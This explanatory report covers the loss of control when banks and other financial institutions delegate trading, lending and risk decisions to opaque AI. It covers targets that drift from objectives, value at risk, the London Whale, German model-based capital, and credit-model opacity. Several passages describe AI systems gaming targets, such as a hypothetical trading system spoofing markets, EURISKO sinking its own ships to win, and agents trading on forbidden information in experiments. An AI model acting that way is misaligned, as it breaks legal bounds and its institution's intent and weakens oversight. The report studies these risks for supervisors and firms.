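# Loss of control over objectives when financial institutions delegate decisions to opaque AI systems

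## What financial institutions delegate to AI and what losing control means

Banks, insurers, lenders and funds have used computers to help make decisions for decades. Formulas score loan applicants, programs split large share orders into small ones, and models estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In each case the institution delegates by giving a system authority to recommend, make or carry out a decision on its behalf. The institution loses control over its objectives when the system serves a goal the institution didn't intend, or acts beyond what the institution allowed. Loss of control draws attention now because staff find newer AI systems harder to inspect, and because some of them act as well as advise.

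An institution's *objective* is what it wants a decision to achieve, including compliance with legal and prudential limits that it may never have written down. Software needs something measurable to work from, so somebody picks a *target*, a quantity that stands in for the objective. The *approved bounds* are the mandate, limits, laws and policies within which the institution has authorised the system to act. An institution has control as long as the target serves the objective, the system pursues the target, its actions stay within the bounds, and staff can step in when any of these conditions fails.

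### The chain of delegation

An AI system is the last link in a bank's long chain of delegation. The bank's owners want a return on their money and a bank that survives, and they leave a board to run it. The board decides how much risk the bank may take and in which businesses. Executives divide that risk among desks and departments. A trading desk, for example, has a mandate that sets which securities it may trade, the largest position it may hold and the most it may lose. The head of the desk gives part of that mandate to a trader, and an AI system does part of the trader's job.

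Each step makes the instruction narrower and easier to measure. "A sound and profitable bank" becomes a return on capital, then desk revenue within limits, then the average price paid on one order. People along the chain fill in what the instruction leaves out. A trader whose boss asks for cheap shares knows that misleading the market is illegal, that the client wants the shares today, and that a colleague is buying them too. Traders sometimes ignore what they know, especially when their bonuses reward them for it, so parts of the original objective were being lost long before AI. But a fixed program or a trading model has only the target, the data and whatever limits someone coded.

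In trading, an institution can delegate to AI the price forecast, the decision to buy or sell, or only the execution, meaning the timing and size of orders once a person has decided. In lending, the board decides what loan losses it will tolerate, the credit department turns that into a policy on who may borrow, and a model estimates each applicant's probability of default. Staff usually choose the cut-off, and the model's estimates determine which applicants fall on each side of it. In risk management, the model often only estimates possible losses or flags suspicious payments. But trading desks' limits depend on the loss estimates, so an error in one estimate can loosen the limits on every desk without anyone there noticing.

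Financial institutions can delegate decisions to AI more easily than they can delegate responsibility for them. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, told Reuters that the FCA would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents under existing rules. One of those rules, the senior managers regime, makes named executives answerable for their areas. Firms are less settled on who should be responsible. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution. Only 18% of financial firms did, while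 a larger share of firms wanted to decide case by case.

### Four types of system

The oldest type is the fixed-rule algorithm, which follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 2% below the purchase price." Such a program can still surprise its owners, particularly when it runs fast or interacts with other programs, but staff can find the rule that caused any action.

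Developers train a statistical model on past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. Statistical models range from logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, to neural networks with many layers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the most popular kind was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported. A person can read a small statistical model, but a large one is often an opaque system, meaning that staff can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reliably reconstruct the reasons for an output.

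A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error. It takes actions in a simulated or real market, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward over time. On a trading desk, the reward might be profit or cost saved. Because nobody shows the learner the right action, it can find tactics that nobody thought of, including ones nobody would have approved. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, discussed AI in trading in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* According to Global Trading's report of the same name, he warned of "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that their human traders may not fully understand, and added that heads of trading would be accountable for what went wrong.

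Language-model agents are the newest type. A language model is a large neural network trained on vast amounts of text. An AI agent built on one splits a goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases, order entry or payments, checks the results and revises its plan. People can instruct it in ordinary sentences, which makes delegation very easy. Unlike a fixed program, it can also draw on what its training text contained about law and custom, though the institution has no guarantee that it will. Among the firms that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed, 75% were at least piloting classical machine learning (its name for the statistical family above), 71% generative AI and 52% agents.

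### One trading desk, four ways to lose control

People use "loss of control" to mean four different problems, and a hypothetical trading desk can illustrate all four. The desk buys and sells shares for an asset manager's funds and has authorized an AI system to execute orders. The desk's objective is to get the funds the shares they want, lawfully and at a fair cost.

**The target is badly chosen.** The desk scores the system on the shares it buys, comparing the average price paid with the price when the order arrived. Suppose a fund orders 100,000 shares at £10.00. The system buys 60,000 at an average of £10.01, then waits for a better price, and the shares end the day at £10.50. By the desk's measure, the order cost a penny a share, or £600. The score leaves out the 40,000 shares the system didn't buy, which would now cost the fund £20,000 more than when the order arrived. Testing the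 code against its specification would find no fault, because the system did what the desk asked and the mistake is in the specification.

**The system has learned something other than the target.** Suppose the desk fixes the score by charging for every share left unbought, and trains a new version on three years of prices in which sharp rises mostly reversed within the hour. The desk wanted the system to learn to keep total cost low, but it learned to wait after a sharp rise, because waiting nearly always saved money in the training data. If sharp rises then stop reversing for a year, the system still waits and costs climb. The score gets worse too, whereas under the badly chosen target it looked fine while the fund lost money. But the score reveals the problem only after the market changes, because until then a system that had learned the right thing would have behaved in much the same way.

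AI researchers call a mismatch between what a system pursues in practice and what its developers or users intended *misalignment*. The term covers both a badly chosen target and a wrongly learned one. The desk can fix a badly chosen target by thinking harder about what it wants, but it can only find a wrongly learned one by testing the system under conditions that the training data lacked.

**The system acts outside its approved bounds.** The desk's policy caps the system at a tenth of the day's trading in any share. The law also forbids spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. The system might post large sell orders, wait for the price to fall, cancel them and buy. It would be pursuing a sound target and scoring very well, but the same pattern from a human trader would look like a crime. Whether a bound holds depends largely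 on how it is enforced. If separate software enforces the cap, it will block an excessive order whatever the system has learned. A rule in the compliance manual or a sentence in an agent's instructions can't block an order.

**Staff cannot see or stop the system in time.** The head of a trading desk may read a report every hour while the system sends thousands of orders between reports. Or she may spot a problem at once, but only the vendor can switch the system off, or a sudden halt would leave a fund holding one half of a paired trade. If the system is opaque, she may watch every order go out and still be unable to tell a mistake from a tactic. This loss of control can make any of the other problems worse, but it can also happen alone. A fixed-rule program with a typing error can just as easily act too fast for staff to notice or stop it.

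These distinctions affect what each piece of evidence can show. A runaway program with a coding error shows that firms can fail to stop their machines, but not whether trained systems pick up the wrong aims. When an AI agent trades on forbidden information in a laboratory, the experiment shows that a system can violate a limit, but leaves open whether a real bank's controls would have caught the violation.

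### How much institutions delegate now

The best recent count covers the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the FCA. It appeared on 26 October 2026. The regulators had answers from 196 firms, among them banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full survey, which held the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results by level of authority:

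| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents using them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy: start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent. With 105 respondents, 2% is about two firms. A further 14% of respondents had no agents yet but planned to introduce them within a year. Even counting planned use, no more than 9% expected to use agents for the most sensitive work, which is executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

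JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This is consistent with a paper on agents from UK regulators, which Digital Watch summarised in *The future of agentic AI*. The paper uses five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. It placed most working systems at the assistant level, where the user carries out the action, or the operator level, where the system completes a bounded task once someone has authorised it.

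The 2024 edition also contains a figure of 2%, but the two figures don't establish a trend because they measure different things. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked 118 firms about their AI use cases, and 2% of the use cases made decisions fully autonomously. The 2026 figure is a share of firms, and the question covered only agents. A bank with fifty uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have added only one autonomous case to the 2024 count, whereas one broadly autonomous agent is enough to include a whole firm in the 2026 count.

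The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide, 203 of them fintechs, between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were at least piloting agents, including 23% that were past the pilot stage. The share at least piloting agents was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and participation was voluntary, so keen adopters were probably more likely to respond. The adoption figures also measure how mature a firm's use of agents is, not what the agents may do unsupervised, so the 52% cannot be compared with any row of the UK table.

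Survey results on AI autonomy can vary widely with how the term is defined. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The gap between the 93% and the UK's 2% is most likely a matter of wording, since a firm whose agents act within predefined rules could fairly answer yes to a question about "autonomy".

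Counting the firms that use AI also hides how unevenly it is spread. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported in the 2026 UK survey (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning that a failure could significantly affect the business, down from 16% in 2024, though the number of such systems still rose.

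### A new control problem, or ordinary model risk

Regulators and firms read this evidence in two ways. Some see a new kind of control problem. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which looks ahead to 2030, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and argues that this changes the nature of the risk. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop to approve everything an agent does before it takes effect. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as further illustration of how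 hard it is to align and control agents, singly and in groups.

The FPC is also concerned about a risk that no single firm can resolve. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that many agents responding to similar information could speed up withdrawals and sales, even if each one operates as its owner intended. The market as a whole could then behave in a way nobody wanted, even though every desk had its own system under control.

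Others see a familiar risk on a small scale. Banks have long depended on models that few of their staff fully understand, and they use model risk management to validate, approve, monitor and retire each one. On this view, an agent is one more model to put through that process. UK Finance (2025), the trade association for British banking, argued that regulators should not add rules for agents prematurely and should aim any new expectations at specific points of real uncertainty. The *Mills Review* discusses how risk is changing but also sees no reason to rush into writing rules. The FPC itself considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far.

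Hall has made statements that support both readings. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at present from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A year later he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The statements are compatible because the first describes the present and the second a possibility. A fair part of the wider dispute is also between claims about current conditions and claims about what could happen.

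The sceptics have the stronger case on the present scale of delegation. Very few firms let an agent start and finish anything important alone, and lenders and trading desks were familiar with the problem of badly chosen targets before they had agents. The sceptics' case is weaker on whether firms are applying their existing risk controls to the new systems. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey said they had deep knowledge of the AI they buy from vendors, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves, and that 54% named applying model risk management to vendors' models as a difficulty. Of the full-survey respondents, 94% had a firmwide AI policy, but DIGIT reports that about half said they had ongoing monitoring of their systems and about half reviewed them periodically.

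## How a measurable target departs from what the institution wants

Suppose a bank's directors want to earn a return without endangering the bank, and they let a program choose investments. Staff turn the directors' goal into a target and a limit in several steps, and each step leaves out part of that goal.

Suppose a bank wants a good return without "endangering the bank". It first measures return, usually as profit over a fixed period. If the period is a year, a loan that pays interest for three years and defaults in the fourth counts as a success in each of the first three. The bank then replaces "endangering the bank" with the chance of losing money on what it holds. This mostly leaves out other ways a bank can fail, such as depositors leaving or other banks no longer lending to it. Next, the bank summarises the possible losses in one number estimated from past data, which gives little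 weight to anything that hasn't happened yet. Finally, it writes an instruction such as "make the highest expected profit while keeping the risk number under £5 million".

A careful manager with a £5 million risk limit would probably start to worry when the risk number reached £4.9 million. The program will keep adding risk up to the limit whenever doing so raises expected profit. The directors meant £5 million as the most they could tolerate, but it becomes the amount the bank carries on an ordinary day. Some targets leave out risk altogether. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a program sold a large position at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price.

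### Value at risk

On trading desks the risk number is often *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. If L is the loss and α is the confidence level, value at risk is the smallest amount v for which

P(L > v) ≤ 1 − α

If a portfolio's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is v, losses should exceed v on no more than one day in a hundred. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, v is 2.33 times their standard deviation. A £10 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% therefore has a value at risk of 2.33 × 1% × £10 million, or £233,000.

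A 99% value-at-risk figure does not measure how large losses can be on the worst 1% of days. For example, a position that works like selling insurance might earn £20,000 on 995 days in every thousand and lose £3 million on the other five. Its expected profit is £4,900 a day, and because it loses money on only 0.5% of days, its 99% value at risk shows no loss. A program told to maximise profit under a value-at-risk limit could keep adding to this position without ever reaching the limit, even though nobody had told it to hide risk.

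Splitting the limit among desks can make the omission harder to spot. If three desks each hold one such position and their bad days are independent, every desk reports a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one desk has its bad day is about 1.5%, so their combined value at risk is £2.96 million.

A different measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses beyond the cut-off. At a 97.5% level it is about £584,000 for the single position above, so it does reflect the danger. International capital rules for trading have moved towards this measure. But staff still have to estimate it, and using estimates to choose between positions creates a problem whichever measure they use.

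### Choosing by the lowest estimate

In a simple example, 100 positions all have a true risk of 10 units. The bank's model estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. The estimates average 10, so a validation team that checked all 100 would find no bias. An optimiser then picks the ten positions with the lowest estimates.

The lowest ten of 100 normal draws lie, on average, about 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. The reported risk of the ten chosen positions therefore averages about 6.5 (10 − 1.73 × 2), while their true risk is still 10. This gap arises without any cheating or decline in the model's quality. The positions differ only in their errors, so choosing the lowest estimates selects the positions whose risk the model understates most. Decision analysts call this selection effect the optimiser's curse.

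The damage comes when the bank uses the reported risk to decide how much to hold. Suppose its total risk limit is 100 and, for simplicity, risks add up. The ten positions have a true risk of 100 but a reported risk of only 65. The bank can enlarge them by about half before the reported risk exceeds the limit, which raises the true risk to about 150.

A stronger optimiser makes the gap wider because it has more candidates to choose from:

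| Positions searched | Average reported risk of the ten chosen | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 10 |

Positions differ in their true risk, so an optimiser finds some that are safer and some that only look safer. Suppose true risks also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Half of the apparent improvement is then genuine. The ten positions with the lowest reported risk out of 100 have a reported risk of about 5.1 and a true risk of about 7.6. Searching 10,000 positions lowers the true risk to about 5.3 but the reported risk to about 0.5, so the gap between them nearly doubles. A wider search can therefore reduce the bank's true risk while making its risk report less reliable.

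One remedy is to estimate the chosen positions again with a model whose errors are independent of the first model's. In the original example, the new model would estimate the ten positions at about 10. But a second model trained on the same data will share many of the first one's errors and give false reassurance.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, held the positions. They were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and a task force of the bank's management published its own account the same year.

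At the end of 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought new ones that they expected to offset the old. By the Senate's account, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too, and senior management temporarily raised the bank's limit. At the end of that month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model. Its reported value at risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, with no matching cut in its positions.

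The task force found that staff ran the new model through a chain of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended, which probably halved the measured volatility. The task force also saw some evidence that reviewers had hurried because of the pressure on the limit and might have overlooked flaws. On 10 April the portfolio lost $415 million, more than six times the January figure. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

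The selection effect applies here to models rather than positions. The office believed that the old model overstated its risk, and it may have been right. But its staff had much more reason to look for faults in that model, which produced an inconvenient number, than in its replacement. If an error in the replacement had raised the risk figure, they would probably have found it within days.

The new model was only one cause of the loss. The Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so other measures showed trouble and managers let the trades continue. Traders also hid some of the losses by misstating the value of their positions. The case is good evidence that a firm under pressure can end up with a measure that understates its risk, but one case can't show how often that happens.

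### What German banks' models reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used a much larger body of data on German lending to study what happened after Germany introduced the Basel II capital rules in 2007. Capital here means funding from a bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to almost any company needed the same amount of capital. Under the new alternative, a bank could use its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

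The data came from the central bank's credit register, which records loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and together they accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported default estimates that set its capital for some loans but had no effect on its capital for others.

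This made it possible to compare estimates from two banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Both banks estimated the probability that the firm would default within twelve months, but only one bank's estimate was used to set its required capital. The two estimates should agree on average, since they predict the same event. Between 2008 and 2012, the estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others. For a typical borrower, with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of that size would raise the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

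In every year of the sample, more borrowers defaulted than those estimates implied. Germany's recession in this period doesn't explain the pattern, because where the estimates had no effect on capital, they matched actual defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans.

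Most of that shortfall, €24.4 billion, came from the quarter of loans that the banks reported as safest. The average estimated default probability there was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. The selection effect would produce some of this gap, because sorting loans by reported risk puts the largest underestimates in the lowest group. But random error alone would make the estimates in the riskiest quarter too high, and they were too low there as well. The comparison of two banks lending to one firm doesn't depend on sorting loans by reported risk.

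Banks had to show that they had used each of these models internally for at least three years, get a supervisor's approval, and validate the model annually. The models that set capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still give all of them too low a probability of default, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem.

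It is harder to establish whether the banks knew about the understatement. They charged average interest of 8.8% on loans under the model-based approach and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that someone at the banks had noticed the extra risk. However, the researchers had to infer those rates from repayment patterns and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They found no sign that banks lowered the risk estimate for an existing borrower when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The understatement was larger for loans granted after the reform than for those granted just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

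The models also used some judgement, such as a view of how well a firm was managed, and loan officers could overrule the result. If officers had stopped recording bad impressions, the estimates would have fallen without anyone changing the model. Behn and colleagues compare the outcome to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Two further results suggest that incentives mattered. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower estimates for the same firm in the same year, and the distortion was greater under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

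### What carries over to AI

People did the optimising in both cases, without modern AI. An AI system that chooses trades or loans can operate under the same conditions, in which an imperfect number stands in for safety and somebody gains when it is low. The system needs no motive to exploit the number's errors, because selecting for low estimates favours options whose risk is underestimated. It can also search far more widely than a committee can. JPMorgan's staff replaced one model with another, while a trained system might compare thousands of portfolios against the same risk estimate before anyone reviews the estimate.

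The evidence about motives applies much less well to AI systems. The Senate could read the traders' emails and question their managers, and the German interest rates give some indication of what lenders privately believed, but an opaque system may offer nothing comparable. Those interest rates helped to expose the gap because they reflected a separate judgment of risk that the capital formula did not use. If one system both set the interest rate and estimated the default probability, and its target rewarded low capital, the bank could lose that check too.

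In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to find ways of structuring trades and classifying loans that reduce capital charges, faster than supervisors can respond. This is reasonable to expect, given what German banks did without AI, but the article cites no case of a bank's AI system doing this.

### Objectives for a crisis

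So far the directors' objective has been clear enough but hard to measure. Danielsson and Uthemann, of the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue that for the worst events no one can even state the objective beforehand. Their paper *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023, revised 2024) begins with the shortage of data. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, so ten years of its records will usually contain none.

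Crises also usually spread through a new channel, even though they share broad causes such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safety. The 2008 crisis spread through American mortgages packaged into complex securities, and the authorities learned which data they should have been watching only after the losses began. If they had known earlier, they could have prevented the crisis, so the crises that do happen are mostly ones nobody prepared for.

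The goals change as well. A supervisor normally enforces existing law, but in a severe crisis a parliament may rewrite the law overnight, as Switzerland's authorities did with emergency rules when Credit Suisse failed in 2023. Ministers decide who will bear the losses, using facts and interests that emerge only in the meeting. Economists call this an incomplete contract, an agreement that can't list every contingency because the parties don't know them all.

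Much of this argument concerns public authorities, though Danielsson and Uthemann think AI is well suited to routine supervision, where data are plentiful and the rules do not change. The argument also applies to private banks because their objectives change. They suggest that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and try to survive on the other. A target based on average profit can be badly wrong for that one day. Suppose one strategy earns £1 million on each of 999 days and loses £900 million on the other, while a second earns a steady £50,000 a day. Over the thousand days the first makes £99 million and the second £50 million, so a system scored on average profit chooses the first. If the bad day comes within the first year of trading, a bank that began with £600 million of capital becomes insolvent.

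EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in a naval war game in the 1980s, illustrates the general difficulty. It won partly by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. No one had thought to forbid this, because a human admiral wouldn't need such a rule. The organisers changed the rules to stop it, and EURISKO won again.

When an AI system does well at simple, frequent tasks, managers get used to accepting its advice and give it harder work because it is cheap and has been right so far. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, a talk to banking supervisors and researchers, calls this an AI version of the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. He calls the result "wrong way risk", meaning that the system has the least knowledge to draw on when the decision matters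 most. He also doubts firms' promises always to keep a human in the loop, because removing that person will save a lot of money.

The routine record is weak evidence of how a system will perform under unusual conditions. If a system makes 1,000 independent decisions without a serious error, the bank can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, but only for decisions drawn from the same conditions. Another 10,000 calm-market decisions would tighten the estimate for calm markets but provide almost no evidence about a week in which no buyer can be found.

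Any claim about how far trust in AI agents will spread is still a forecast. Very few UK firms yet let agents act with broad autonomy, which suggests that most managers either recognise that agents can do routine work well and still fail in a crisis, or are cautious for some other reason.

### People face the same gap

One objection is that human managers can't foresee crises either, because they have the same few cases to learn from. Experienced people at a large bank caused the London Whale losses. Danielsson and Uthemann concede much of this, writing that people struggle with crisis decisions for the same reasons and that the problem is as difficult for AI as for human regulators, "if not more so".

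Danielsson and Uthemann say "more so" because people can improvise when their instructions don't cover a situation, and they doubt that current AI can. Officials and bankers meet, share information they had kept private, and borrow ideas from unrelated problems. In 1992, for example, Sweden's central bank came up with the idea of splitting failed lenders into a good bank and a bad bank. The doubt about AI is the part of the argument most likely to become outdated, because it depends on how capable the models are. A modern language model has been trained on text about the Swedish case and EURISKO, and might well make a sensible suggestion. Even a much better model would still have few crises to learn from and no settled objective.

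A trader who ignores the spirit of an instruction can lose a bonus or go to prison. In the Systemic Risk Centre article, the two economists also observe that such penalties mean nothing to an algorithm. This is true but slightly overstated, because developers can build a penalty into a system's training. They then have to specify what it punishes, which brings back the original difficulty, whereas the threat of dismissal works on a person even for conduct that nobody had thought to prohibit. A system trained that way may also simply weigh the penalty against profit.

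A bank doesn't need to foresee every crisis if it limits how much it can lose in any of them. A leverage ratio, for example, requires a bank to have capital equal to at least a fixed percentage of its total assets, regardless of how risky its models estimate them to be. With a minimum of 3%, a bank with £100 billion of assets needs £3 billion of capital. Because the rule doesn't use risk estimates, an optimiser can't reduce the requirement by choosing assets whose risk is underestimated. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) review the research since Basel II. They conclude that large banks often used their modelling discretion to reduce their capital, and they favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, combined with strong capital standards.

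Limits like these also have a drawback. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, put loans into a few broad groups with one capital charge for each, and critics soon pointed out that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a group. A leverage ratio treats all assets alike, so it has this weakness to a greater degree. Applying both kinds of limit to banks therefore works better, because the risk-based one discourages the most dangerous assets and the fixed one still holds when the risk estimates are wrong.

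Even a good set of limits leaves some decisions to the system. Danielsson describes an institution that must choose whether to sell at once or hold on when a shock hits. Selling early is right if a crisis follows and wrong if it doesn't, and the answer depends partly on what other institutions are about to do. A cap on losses may even force the sale at the worst moment, and if many firms have similar caps, they will sell together. The bank can't specify the right choice in advance, but it can specify when the system must stop making that choice, for example after a daily loss of more than twice its value at risk, and name the person who then takes over. The bank can set this rule without a theory of the next crisis, but the person it names must understand the positions well enough to take charge of them within minutes.

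## Why an opaque credit model can hide what it is optimising

The German banks' default estimates were too low, but researchers could compare them with what borrowers later did. A lender that lets a machine-learning model decide who gets a loan can make this comparison only for approved applicants, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have behaved. It also may not know which facts about an applicant the model relied on. The lender can therefore test the model, find it accurate, and still be wrong to believe that it measures ability to repay.

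### From application to stated reason

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a £10,000 car loan. The bank takes her income, job and address from the form, then adds a credit bureau's record of her past borrowing and perhaps a few hundred details of how she runs her current account. Some lenders also look at rent and employment records. These records can help people with little credit history, but the US Federal Reserve has warned that they can also act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

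A bank trains its credit model on past loans, each labelled with its outcome. A common label is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within the first year. The model learns to predict this label, so a borrower who keeps up the payments by running up debt elsewhere counts as a success.

The model calculates from her details that she has a 6.2% chance of default. Managers have set the cut-off at 5%, so the bank turns her down. A second program then works out which inputs raised her score the most, and a table that compliance staff wrote turns the top few into phrases such as "income too low for the amount requested". So the reason she reads comes from this second calculation, which can be wrong even when the model is working properly.

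### What the bank never observes

Lenders train credit models on the loans they granted, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) points out that this biases the sample.

Suppose 1,000 past applicants had recently changed jobs. Loan officers turned down 900 of them and approved the 100 who had healthy savings, which the officers asked about but didn't record. Three of the 100 defaulted. If other borrowers also default at a rate of 3%, a model trained on these loans learns that a recent job change doesn't affect the risk of default. The bank then lets the model decide, and it approves all of the next 1,000 job changers. Again, 900 of them lack healthy savings. If 12% of those 900 and 3% of the other 100 default, the bank has 111 defaults where the model predicted 30.

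If the model wrongly rates a group as safe, the bank loses money, but the bad loans enter the next set of training data and help to correct the mistake. If the model wrongly rates a group as risky, the mistake can last indefinitely, because the bank rejects everyone in the group and gets no new repayment data that could correct it. The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the problem either, because they normally use only approved loans too.

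Statisticians try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which assigns likely outcomes to rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) notes that models built from decision trees are a poor choice for this because they can't extrapolate. If a lender has never approved anyone earning less than £15,000, such a model treats an income of £6,000 much like one of £15,000. The paper recommends using a different kind of model and labelling only the rejected applicants with very high or very low scores.

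The labels are still guesses, however. A bank can collect actual repayment outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject. If it lends £10,000 to each of 500 such people, 12% default and it loses £6,000 on each default, the experiment costs about £360,000 before interest, so a manager with a loss target has a reason not to run it.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different things

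Even among approved borrowers, several models usually fit the data about equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term *underspecification* for training procedures that can return many models with equal accuracy on test data but different behaviour elsewhere. In some experiments they trained the same image model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that start the process. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores diverged on corrupted images or photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. Their main examples came from vision, language and medicine, so they don't show how large the effect is in lending.

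Suppose that, among a bank's applicants, income and postcode predict each other perfectly. A model that uses only income and another that uses only postcode can then give every applicant in the test data the same score. If the main employer in a prosperous town closes, the income model raises its risk estimates as soon as applicants report lower pay. The postcode model keeps rating the town as safe until enough people there have defaulted and someone retrains it.

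The postcode model also turns down a well-paid nurse who has just moved to a poor district. In the United States, using it may amount to redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, usually Black ones. The bank can't determine from its accuracy test which of the two models it has.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Banks often try to find out with *Shapley values*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In lending, the players are the facts about an applicant, known as features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If there are d features, feature i receives

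φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in the expected score from also learning feature i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on the expected score over every order in which one could reveal the applicant's features. The values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

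The model requires a value for every feature, so "knowing only the features in S" means filling in the rest, and the formula doesn't specify how. The *marginal* (or interventional) version uses values from other people, whether or not the combination makes sense. The *conditional* version uses only values from people who have the same values for the features in S.

Suppose the bank has the income-only model, where a higher score means more risk, and an applicant with a low income scores 40 points above average. There are two orders for revealing her income and postcode. Under the marginal version, revealing her income adds 40 points in either order and revealing her postcode adds nothing, so income gets 40 points and postcode gets zero.

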